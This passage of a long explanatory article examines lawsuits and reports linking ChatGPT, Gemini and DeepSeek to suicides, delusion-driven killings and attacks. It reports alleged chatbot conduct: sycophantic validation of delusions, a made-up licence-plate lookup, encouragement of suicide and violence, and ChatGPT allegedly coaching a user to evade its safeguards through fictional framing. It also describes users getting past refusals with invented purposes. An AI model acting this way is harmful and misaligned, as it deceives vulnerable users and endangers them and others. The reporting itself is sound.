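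ChatGPT had told Adam that his plans made sense, but it praised Zane during what he had made clear were his last hours. The word "home" in Sewell Setzer's final exchange was ambiguous, but Zane's intent was clear because ChatGPT had discussed the suicide note. The full 69-page transcript would show whether ChatGPT also tried to dissuade Zane, and how hard.

Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, opened four chats on 1 June 2025, the day he died. In the last one he asked for practical information. When ChatGPT hesitated, he gave an innocent purpose, and it thanked him for clearing that up and answered. A later message made his real purpose plain, but the lawyers say it triggered no alert and nobody intervened.

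Amaurie's excuse resembles Adam's fictional character, but there is much less evidence of what came before it because Amaurie had deleted most of his conversations. His lawyers quote a reply telling him he was not "broken or hopeless" and that ChatGPT was "someone in your corner", which could come from a supportive conversation or from one that kept him away from other people. The surviving chat is better evidence of how easily he got around a safeguard than of how ChatGPT affected his state of mind.

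Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, turned to ChatGPT because of anxiety, suicidal thoughts and questions about his gender identity. His family alleges that it gave him detailed information about the method he used. His case is unusual because he asked ChatGPT what it would take for human reviewers to report a chat. It replied that escalation to the authorities was rare and "usually only for imminent plans with specifics". On 3 August 2025 he gave it such a plan and described his preparations step by step over the hours before his death, but nobody came.

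ChatGPT had not quite promised to send help, but its answer implied that a message like his might bring some. OpenAI's stated policy, still on its website when Tuquero wrote that December, was not to refer self-harm cases to the police. If the same policy applied in early August, OpenAI would not have referred any message about suicide to the police, however specific. A language model cannot reliably describe its maker's procedures unless its training or instructions include them, so ChatGPT may have only produced a plausible answer.

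Joshua's lawyers believe that he shared his plan because of that answer and then waited to be rescued. Their summary quotes no message in which he says so, but his question about human review makes their interpretation credible.

### Alice Carrier and Austin Gordon

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Alice had started using ChatGPT in 2023 and began asking it about suicide the following year. At first it told her to contact a crisis line or emergency services, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Her mother alleges that its replies became more intimate as OpenAI made ChatGPT sound more human, and that it criticised Alice's partner.

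ChatGPT continued to suggest a crisis line when Alice told it that she had attempted suicide. Alice objected that crisis lines were not helpful, and ChatGPT agreed with her. A counsellor might also have accepted that a helpline had failed her, but would then have looked for someone else who could help. The lawsuit quotes ChatGPT as writing, "Maybe this is just the end." Her mother says that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never sent the conversations to human reviewers.

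Global News' *‘My daughter is gone’* reports that Alice's girlfriend was also asking ChatGPT for guidance in those final days, and that it did not urge either of them to get help. In no other case here did a second person consult the same product during the same crisis. If the report is right, ChatGPT may have missed a chance to get Alice help through someone who was worried about her. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version Alice had used was no longer available.

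Austin Gordon, 40, of Colorado, died in late October or early November 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT presented death to him as peaceful and reworked *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book he had loved as a child, into what her complaint calls a "suicide lullaby". With Adam, ChatGPT had instead made admiring comments about a plan of his own. OpenAI called Austin's death tragic and said it was reviewing the filing.

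### Mathias Habib and Sophie Rottenberg

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died in April 2026. He was religious, did very well at school, and liked painting and photography. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The family alleges that ChatGPT brought up philosophy on its own and persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would free him.

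His case is unusual because little in it resembles an open crisis. The lawyers' announcement describes no earlier attempt, no request for information about methods and no messages announcing a plan. It also doesn't quote the chats, so outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT raised these ideas first. His father told KQED that the conversations made Mathias believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Mathias had written on the back of one of his paintings, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." The inscription suggests that the ideas mattered to him, but it doesn't show where he got them or that they led to his death.

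It is also uncertain how much the teenager used ChatGPT. One of the family's lawyers describes months of philosophical conversations, but the teenager's father describes "a few conversations" over three months, which would be very little compared with Adam's four hours a day. Even a short discussion could affect a teenager deeply, but with so little use, it would be harder to attribute his death to dependence on the product.

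Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, fits the pattern poorly for a different reason. She died in February 2025, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which Sophie had prompted to act as a therapist called Harry. In an essay for The New York Times that August, Reiley described replies that urged Sophie to reach out to someone and seek professional help. Sophie was already seeing a human therapist, from whom she hid her suicidal thoughts. About two months before her death, she told her parents she was suicidal.

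So Harry did not keep Sophie's crisis a secret from everyone, and Reiley describes nothing like the praise that Zane received. But she criticises the chatbot for helping Sophie revise her suicide note and for lacking a human professional's duty to act when a patient is in danger. She told the television station WKBW that the family can never know whether, without ChatGPT, Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person. Sophie might also have confided in nobody without it.

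### Models and the safety changes of late 2025

| Person | Date of death | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg | February 2025 | Not named in her mother's essay |
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Amaurie Lacey | 1 June 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Alice Carrier | 2 July 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Zane Shamblin | 25 July 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Joshua Enneking | Early August 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Austin Gordon | Late October or early November 2025 | GPT-4o |
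| Mathias Habib | April 2026 | Not named in his lawyers' announcement |

*New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death* (Ridder, 2026) identifies the model Alice used, based on the lawsuit. The predominance of GPT-4o in these cases is weaker evidence against that model than it seems, because it was ChatGPT's standard model from May 2024 until August 2025. Most users who died in that period would have been using it even if it was no more dangerous than any other.

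OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours of use and be notified if ChatGPT detects signs of potential harm. The company also began introducing software that estimates whether a user is under 18, and said in October that it would test new models for emotional reliance. On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", Tuquero reports.

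Austin died about two weeks later. Parental controls could not have helped a 40-year-old man, and OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to customers who preferred it. In February 2026, OpenAI was still only planning a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified when the user may need support.

Mathias died after all the changes of late 2025. If his three months of conversations ran up to his death, at least the last of them took place after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. He was also young enough for the protections aimed at teenagers. But parents are alerted only if they have linked their accounts and the software recognises danger, and it may miss the danger in a discussion of whether a good person must suffer, which can look much like philosophy homework.

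## What happened where a chatbot is said to have fed a delusion?

Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin wanted to die, but nobody has suggested that they had lost touch with reality. Stein-Erik Soelberg, by contrast, believed his mother was spying on him through her printer, and Jonathan Gavalas believed he had an "AI wife" who was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. Lawyers for their estates and families blame chatbots for these beliefs. On this theory, a chatbot could be to blame for a death even if it never mentioned dying, so long as it helped to create beliefs that made killing or dying seem to make sense.

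### How a conversation could reinforce a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with complete conviction, whatever the evidence against it, and that other people from the same background do not share. Many delusions concern persecution, and others concern a special power or mission. The two often occur together, since someone who believes they have a divine task may also expect enemies. Delusions can occur in schizophrenia, mania and severe depression, and after drug use. They often begin when a person gives a private meaning to something they really observed.

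A blinking printer in his mother's home office disturbed Soelberg, and he told ChatGPT about it. According to the complaint described in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, ChatGPT replied that this was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew. If the lawyers' account is right, ChatGPT went beyond agreeing with him and turned his unease about the printer into an accusation against his mother.

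The user then has a reason to look for more signs and reports them to the chatbot. The conversation already treats the printer as a spying device, so a reply that assumes this fits better than one that starts afresh. Such a reply can feel to the user like independent confirmation, even though the chatbot has only the user's account to go on. Lawyers for Soelberg's estate, quoted by Hagens Berman, the firm that represents it, wrote that ChatGPT "reflected that instability back at him, but with greater authority".

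A friend might interrupt this by pointing out that printers normally blink, but friends, unlike the chatbot, aren't available at three in the morning. Someone with a delusion of persecution also tends to see anyone who objects as part of the plot. A mother who insists that the printer is harmless sounds like a conspirator, and if the chatbot agrees that she can't be trusted, the user has little reason to ask her again.

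This mechanism is plausible but not established. People developed delusions long before chatbots and found confirmation in television programmes and newspaper headlines, though those could not answer their questions. A chatbot can offer an ordinary explanation instead of agreeing, but often it doesn't. Psychiatric Times (2025) cites a Stanford study in which chatbots validated delusional beliefs instead of challenging them. The false belief may also come from the chatbot itself, when it is playing a character or inventing a plot.

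### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

Soelberg, 56, had worked in the technology industry and lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. On 5 August 2025 a neighbour asked the police to check on them, and officers found both dead. Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself, probably two days earlier.

His troubles started long before he used ChatGPT. Hagens Berman describes his life before 2018 as "normal", with a marriage, two children and a long career. That year his mental health declined and his marriage ended. He moved in with his mother, drank heavily and showed suicidal behaviour. Police reports from late 2018 onwards record the drinking and suicide threats. That was four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than five before it released GPT-4o, the model he used. Even the lawyers for his mother's estate call him "already mentally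 unstable" when he encountered it. It is unclear from these accounts when he began to think that people were watching him, which is the date that matters most for deciding what ChatGPT added.

He called the chatbot Bobby and considered it his best friend. He posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through their conversations, so the public can read some of the replies without relying on a lawyer's selection. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in these videos ChatGPT tells him that he is not mentally ill, agrees that there is a conspiracy against him and says that he has a divine mission. When he wrote that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT accepted the claim. It also said that a restaurant receipt contained symbols of his mother and a demon. It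 told him that his risk of delusion was close to zero, an answer that would reassure a user just when he had begun to doubt his beliefs.

The complaints describe other replies. The mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life and congratulated him on surviving them, and that it treated delivery drivers, police officers and friends as agents working against him. It allegedly wrote, "They're not just watching you. They're terrified of what happens if you succeed."

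One exchange that Hagens Berman quotes suggests that the grandiose part of Soelberg's delusion may not have come entirely from him. He wrote that he had kept resisting ChatGPT's claim that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. ChatGPT then praised his humility and explained at length why he noticed what a thousand other people would walk past. If he remembered correctly, ChatGPT had made the claim more than once before he accepted it. But he was delusional, and only the earlier chats could confirm his recollection.

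Those chats are much of what is missing. The public ones contain no conversation about killing his mother or himself, so Hagens Berman's statement that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" him to kill her goes further than anything outsiders can read. The estate of Suzanne Adams said in December 2025 that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a news summary, says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement.

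The unpublished conversations could support either side. Soelberg chose what to post, and because he wanted to show the world that he was right, he had little reason to film a reply telling him to see a doctor. The estate's claim that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional is therefore hard to accept on the videos alone. But the conversations from the last days might also contain replies far worse than any he published. OpenAI has the full logs and would have an obvious motive to produce them if they helped its defence, though it may also be obliged to keep a dead user's conversations private.

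Two estates are suing over these deaths. First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California state court. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court, where a judge let her case continue alongside the bank's, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to the bank, did not know that its replies to her son described her as a threat. Pointing to the user's own choices is therefore a weaker defense for OpenAI against her estate's claims than against his.

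The bank alleges that when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it instructed the model not to challenge false premises and to keep conversations going even when they involved danger. A chatbot following such an instruction would have trouble correcting a user's delusion, such as a false belief about a printer. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" but did not address the merits. It said it would review the filings and was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards support. Microsoft did not immediately respond when the suit was filed.

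### Jonathan Gavalas and the missions near Miami

Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, worked with his father, Joel, in the family's consumer debt relief business. He began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for everyday tasks such as help with writing. He was splitting up with his wife and early on told Gemini he was upset about her. Its replies were sympathetic, according to The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters reviewed the transcripts. He was soon discussing with it whether an AI could be sentient.

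NDTV reports that his relatives describe him as stable and successful, with no history of mental illness. This makes his case very different from Soelberg's, and it seems a stronger example of a delusion that began with a chatbot. But the account comes from his family, not a clinician, and a divorce is a serious strain. In late September he suddenly left the business, although he and his father had just been talking about opening another office. He had been using Gemini for weeks by then, so his resignation could as easily be a result of the delusion as a contributing cause.

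The record is also much fuller, because about two weeks after Jonathan's death, his father searched Jonathan's computer and found chat logs that ran to 2,000 printed pages. He sued Google in March 2026. The account of what Gemini told Jonathan to do comes mainly from that complaint, and the Journal's reading of the transcripts provides a partial check.

The father's lawyers allege that Gemini presented itself as a conscious superintelligence that loved Jonathan and had chosen him to lead a war for its freedom. He spoke to it aloud, and it answered in a synthetic voice. It told him that federal agents were following him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. When he sent it a photograph of a black SUV's number plate, it pretended to look up the owner. "Plate received. Running it now," it wrote, according to IBTimes UK. It then told him that the vehicle belonged to the operation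 against him.

With the printer, Soelberg's chatbot interpreted what he saw, whereas Gemini, if the quotation is accurate, made up a check and said it confirmed the delusion. A frightened man who photographs a number plate is looking for outside evidence, and he was unlikely to know that Gemini had no database to search.

According to the complaint, Gemini sent him on 29 September to a storage facility near Miami International Airport, about 90 minutes away by car, where a truck carrying a humanoid robot was supposed to arrive. He was allegedly to intercept the truck, stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). He went armed and in tactical gear, but no truck came and he left.

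The lawyers say that only the truck's absence prevented a mass-casualty attack. No one can know what he would have done, and both the truck and the number-plate search were made up. But he was armed and waiting next to a busy airport for a truck he had never seen, and an ordinary one might have been enough to set off an attack. The danger to strangers does not depend on whether Gemini "meant" any of it.

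The empty road was also a clear test of the delusion, because Gemini had predicted something that anybody could observe, and it had not happened. According to a report on the complaint reposted by a radio station, Money 105.5's *Lawsuit*, Gemini then claimed to have found proof that he was under federal investigation and sent him back to the airport area on further missions to retrieve his wife. If so, the story survived the failed prediction because Gemini, which had helped create it, kept adding to it.

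After those missions failed too, Gemini allegedly told him that they could be together only if he died and became a digital being, and set a deadline of 2 October. It promised that when he closed his eyes, "the very first thing you will see is me", as quoted in Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide*. It drafted a suicide note that described his death as uploading his consciousness to join his AI wife in a pocket universe. His father alleges that he killed himself on the day of the deadline, three days after the first mission.

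Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It added that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Engadget reports that in the transcripts the Journal reviewed, Gemini told him on several occasions that it was an AI engaged in role play and gave him the hotline, but then resumed the scenario.

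This undercuts the complaint's claim, quoted in Fortune (2026), that there were "no safeguards at all", but it doesn't help Google very much. A reminder that the wife is fictional can do little if the chatbot speaks as her again in the next message. A man who thinks federal agents are listening might even take the reminder for a cover story, though there is no published evidence that Gavalas did. The term "role play" raises the possibility that he started this as a game. The full logs could show whether he did and, if so, when he stopped treating it as one.

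The other dispute is over what Google's systems detected. BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports the claim that between August and October Google's software put 38 "sensitive query" flags on Gavalas's account, that no person reviewed the conversations and that nobody restricted his access. Google disputes this. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, was less definite than the complaint when he told O'Brien in an interview that it was not clear whether human reviewers had seen the most alarming chats. Google also pointed to an evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm, but it released Gemini 3 after Gavalas died, so the result is not evidence about the model he used.

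### Alex Taylor

Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie, Florida, had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had also stopped taking his psychiatric medication without his father's knowledge. Either fact could explain a psychotic episode even without chatbot use.

He had used ChatGPT without trouble before. In early 2025 he was using it to write a dystopian novel about corporations that take over the world through AI. He then put the novel aside and tried to build a "moral" AI that would mimic the human soul. He fed Eastern Orthodox texts to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and learned to get around safeguards. These experiments produced Juliet, a voice in ChatGPT that he came to regard as his lover.

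Taylor's relationship with Juliet, a ChatGPT persona, lasted just under two weeks. In mid-April, Juliet told him that she was dying, it hurt, and he should take revenge. Taylor concluded that OpenAI had killed her because she had revealed her powers. In WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns*, his father, Kent, said he had never seen anyone mourn so hard. Taylor searched ChatGPT for traces of her, and when he asked it for pictures, it produced images of a murdered woman. He began to suspect that OpenAI was taunting him.

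His threats against Altman became explicit, and ChatGPT encouraged them. "You should want blood," it told him. "You're not wrong." Rolling Stone obtained the transcripts, which Al-Sibai summarises in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*. Because he deliberately worked around the safeguards, these replies are weaker evidence of how ChatGPT treated a typical user, but that hardly makes them safe. Kent Taylor acknowledges that his son defeated some of the guardrails, and still thinks the technology needs them.

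On 25 April, Kent told his son that the AI was only an echo chamber for what he was already thinking. Taylor punched him, and Kent called the police. While officers were on their way, Taylor wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and could not live without Juliet. He waited outside and ran at the officers with a weapon, and they shot him dead.

Kent does not put all the blame on the chatbot. He says that he had warned the police about his son's illness, and that they sent no crisis team and did not try to calm his son. The police chief says the shooting was justified and his officers had no time to plan a less lethal response. OpenAI told Rolling Stone that people were forming bonds with ChatGPT and that the stakes were higher for vulnerable users. Kent used the technology to write his son's obituary, because he broke down whenever he tried to write it himself. He still calls it a useful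 tool, which makes his criticism of it somewhat more credible.

### Joe Ceccanti

Ceccanti was 48 when he killed himself in August 2025. His widow, Kate Fox, brought the fourth of the suicide suits filed against OpenAI on 6 November that year. Her lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, says that he was one of ChatGPT's earliest users and had no problems with it until GPT-4o came out. According to the summary, he then became convinced that he had broken mathematics and physics, the conversations turned to AI deities, and eventually both his messages and the replies became symbols, gibberish and poetry.

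If that description is accurate, ChatGPT was by then imitating the form of his messages rather than arguing for a false belief. A model trained to continue text will do that readily. A human reader would have recognised such messages as a sign of illness without needing to understand them.

At his wife's urging he tried to stop. The lawyers say that he went through withdrawal and then a breakdown in which he could not recognise himself or her, and that doctors hospitalised him against his will. After his release he started using ChatGPT again and gave up therapy. He died after a behavioural health centre took him in during another acute crisis and released him a few hours later.

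The lawyers' summary mentions no psychiatric history, drug use or other stress from before Fox used GPT-4o. There may have been none, but a plaintiff's lawyer would also have little reason to mention it. Fox's side attributes his collapse after he stopped using ChatGPT to withdrawal from a harmful product, but a psychosis that was already under way could have become obvious in the same week. His return to ChatGPT after treatment is more telling, because his family and doctors knew by then that he was ill, while ChatGPT apparently had no access to that information unless he supplied it. OpenAI said that November that it was reviewing the filings.

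### The killing in Readfield, Maine

Samuel Whittemore, 34, killed his wife, Margaux, and badly injured his mother at his parents' house in Readfield on 18 or 19 February 2025 (reports differ). This is the only one of the five cases in which a court has heard expert evidence about the user's mind; the other four men died.

Two experts testified in October. A forensic psychologist working for the state said that Whittemore had bipolar disorder and was in a manic episode, with delusions, when he attacked the two women. She said he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and talking to it as if it were a companion. In her view, this and stress at work had together pushed him towards instability, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025). The defence's expert said that Whittemore believed robots were taking over the world and that his wife had become part machine.

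Justice Michaela Murphy ruled that Whittemore was not criminally responsible because he was too ill to understand that what he was doing was wrong. He goes to a state psychiatric hospital, not to prison, until he no longer poses a danger to himself or others. Margaux's family objected, and some of them had travelled from France to do so. Jaswant Singh Chail's judge, by contrast, had found him ill but still significantly responsible. Murphy made no finding that ChatGPT made Whittemore ill, and OpenAI was not a party to the case.

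Whittemore's 14 hours a day on ChatGPT may have been a symptom of mania rather than the cause of his illness, even though he had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis. People in a manic episode often sleep very little and pursue one activity with enormous energy, and he had barely slept for four nights before the attack. The heavy use may then have made things worse, and it is hard to tell from testimony given eight months later which came first.

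The psychologist learned about Whittemore's ChatGPT use from Whittemore himself, who told her that it had called him smart and special and said he was doing OK. Nobody has published the chats, and in what is known of them ChatGPT does not mention robots or his wife. The AI Incident Database notes that reports have not established that ChatGPT directly instructed him to be violent. Telling a manic man that he is special and doing fine could still have done harm, if it helped persuade him that he did not need a doctor.

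An entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes Soelberg's crime as the first known killing linked to a chatbot. That was true when the Journal broke the story in August 2025, but Whittemore had killed his wife almost six months earlier. The link to ChatGPT in his case emerged only because he survived and a psychologist asked him how he had been spending his days.

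## What happened where attackers had consulted a chatbot?

Jonathan Gavalas allegedly went armed to the Miami airport area because Gemini had sent him there. Other people, as far as anyone knows, already had a reason to hurt someone when they consulted a chatbot. In those cases, the accusation is that the chatbot helped them, or that its maker noticed the danger and warned no one.

It makes sense to judge a chatbot's help by comparing it with a search engine's. If a few minutes of searching would have turned up the same facts, the chatbot's answer probably made little difference. But a chatbot can also tailor the facts to one person's plan or encourage that person, which a page of links can't do.

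### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing violent scenarios at length. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

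About a dozen employees debated the second question, and some saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company. It later said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported these reasons.

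To meet the threshold, a threat must be credible, meaning the user seems to mean it and to be able to carry it out, and imminent, meaning it is likely to happen soon. Months of violent scenarios with no date attached could fail the test of imminence, however disturbing they were. According to the families' complaint, quoted by Michigan Public, OpenAI had flagged the account for violent "activity and planning". The reviewers found no credible and imminent planning in the same messages. The two findings are compatible, because automatic categories are broad and reviewers are there to correct them, but the difference helps explain why some of the staff wanted to call the police.

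On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT through a second account. Its system for catching banned users had missed the account, so its reviewers had lost track of her after the ban. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, two days after the attack.

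*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia, which is suing the company, says "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but the police already knew a good deal about the attacker. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point they took weapons from the house and later returned them, though the authorities say she used different ones in the attack. She also had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. A call would have told the police that she was now inventing scenes of mass violence. OpenAI had those scenarios, but apparently nobody had both the scenarios and her history.

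### The Canadian response and the new rule

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa in late February. He and his colleagues left the meeting disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and the justice minister threatened new legislation.

In her letter, sent two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She said the company no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it saw a risk of imminent violence, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the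 automatic flags are.

In the letter, written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". OpenAI must therefore have started rethinking its rule while Van Rootselaar was still alive, but the letter does not mention any review of old cases under the new criteria. Solomon seems to have noticed this omission. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP.

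OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) keeps the old wording of an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate one. Its August 2025 policy had said only that it "may" do so. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so if the June 2025 account would qualify now, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" to include a danger with no known date. That is probably the better reading, since a person planning violence has no reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen, but it makes the threshold harder for an outsider to predict or check.

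Altman wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. He did not say that this had caused the deaths. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was authentic. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

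British Columbia and OpenAI are still in dispute over the records. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to give her government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The following month, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the attack (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

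### What ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar

For seven months the case against OpenAI focused mainly on its silence. Then, in late September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were quotations from the chats, without disclosing how it had obtained them. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the article. According to the magazine, OpenAI closed the first account because Van Rootselaar had asked about attacking a famous real place. On the second account, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to get around its safeguards by leaving out real locations and presenting requests as fiction. "You can still be twisted," it wrote. "Just be clever about it." When she added "hypothetically" to a question, it reportedly gave her tactical information.

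The same journalist published a second article in November. It alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on her equipment, helped her fix a problem with it and joined in violent fantasies, according to Joveski (2026) in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*.

If the quotations are genuine, ChatGPT gave her much more than a search engine would have. A search might lead to a forum where people trade tricks for fooling chatbots, but a search engine doesn't coach the user to fool it or play along with a fantasy. Fixing a fault is also easier in conversation, because the user can describe what went wrong, try the suggestion and report back.

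Nobody has confirmed the quotations, though. Solomon called the account "horrifying" and said he could not comment on the details during a police investigation. Eby said that criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate. The RCMP said only that every company it had asked for data had complied, so investigators may well be able to check the quotations even though the public can't. OpenAI did not answer The Canadian Press's questions about the September article, but that is weak evidence either way, since it faces dozens of lawsuits and has good reason to say nothing.

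### Florida State University

The origin of the Florida State chats is much clearer, because WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained them from a state attorney's office. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and injuring six others on the university's campus in April 2025.

According to the station's analysis, quoted in Mother Jones, Ikner's last message to ChatGPT was a basic question about operating his weapon. ChatGPT answered in detail and offered to "tailor" the answer if he had a different model of weapon. The first victim was hit less than three minutes after the reply. In earlier conversations, Ikner had mentioned suicidal thoughts, asked what happens in court to people who attack schools, and asked when the student union would be busiest.

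He could have answered all of those questions with a search engine. News reports cover the trials, many websites show when a building is crowded, and an instruction manual covers the weapon. ChatGPT may have saved him a minute or two at the end, which could matter to someone already at the scene, but it gave him hardly any information that was difficult to find.

Unlike a manual, ChatGPT had a chance to connect the four questions. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they are alarming. In its April post on community safety, OpenAI likewise notes that a message may seem harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations does not. WCTV's account does not cover his settings or how ChatGPT's memory worked, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT had the earlier chats available when he asked the last question.

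Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, partly because of these chats. It has since become a criminal investigation, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). It concerns OpenAI's conduct and is separate from the prosecution of Ikner, whom the magazine still called the alleged attacker a year after the shooting. WCTV's reading of the chats is the main public account of them until a court hears them in evidence.

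OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has said it will cooperate with the state. It says it learned of the attack in late April 2025, found an account it believed was the suspect's, and gave the information to the police without being asked.

According to that reply, weeks before OpenAI's leaders decided not to report Van Rootselaar in the Canadian case, the company knew that someone had apparently consulted ChatGPT before a campus attack. One of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits argues that they made the decision with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence". The timing makes the risk harder to dismiss as theoretical. But a reviewer who knows that such attacks happen still cannot tell from that which of many violent conversations will end in one.

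### Las Vegas, Prestatyn and Tampa

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He killed himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. He had asked ChatGPT about materials for the attack and how to avoid surveillance. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

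The first half of that answer may be true but overlook how a chatbot can make planning easier. Someone who plans an attack with a search engine has to find the right pages, decide which to trust and fit the information together, and may make a mistake or lose interest at any step. Andrea Ringrose works in Vancouver in threat assessment, which involves judging how dangerous a person is and how to intervene. She told Mother Jones that chatbots let people produce in minutes a plan they couldn't have put together themselves. As a soldier, Livelsberger may have needed that help less than most people would.

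The case of a teenager in Finland fits her description better. He attacked three girls at his school in May 2025, after making hundreds of queries to ChatGPT over nearly four months about tactics, concealing evidence and earlier mass killings. CNN reported these details from court documents. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case.

Tristan Roberts, who was 18, murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, near their home in Prestatyn, Wales, on 23 October 2025. Beforehand, he had asked DeepSeek's chatbot to compare two weapons. It refused at first, but answered after he said he was writing a book about serial killers. The answer can't have told him much he couldn't have guessed. DeepSeek was initially more cautious than a search engine, which would have returned results whatever his reason for searching.

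Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey got past ChatGPT's refusals in much the same way. A chatbot can't check whether a book exists, and real crime writers often ask such questions. But Roberts mentioned the book only after the refusal, which was a clue.

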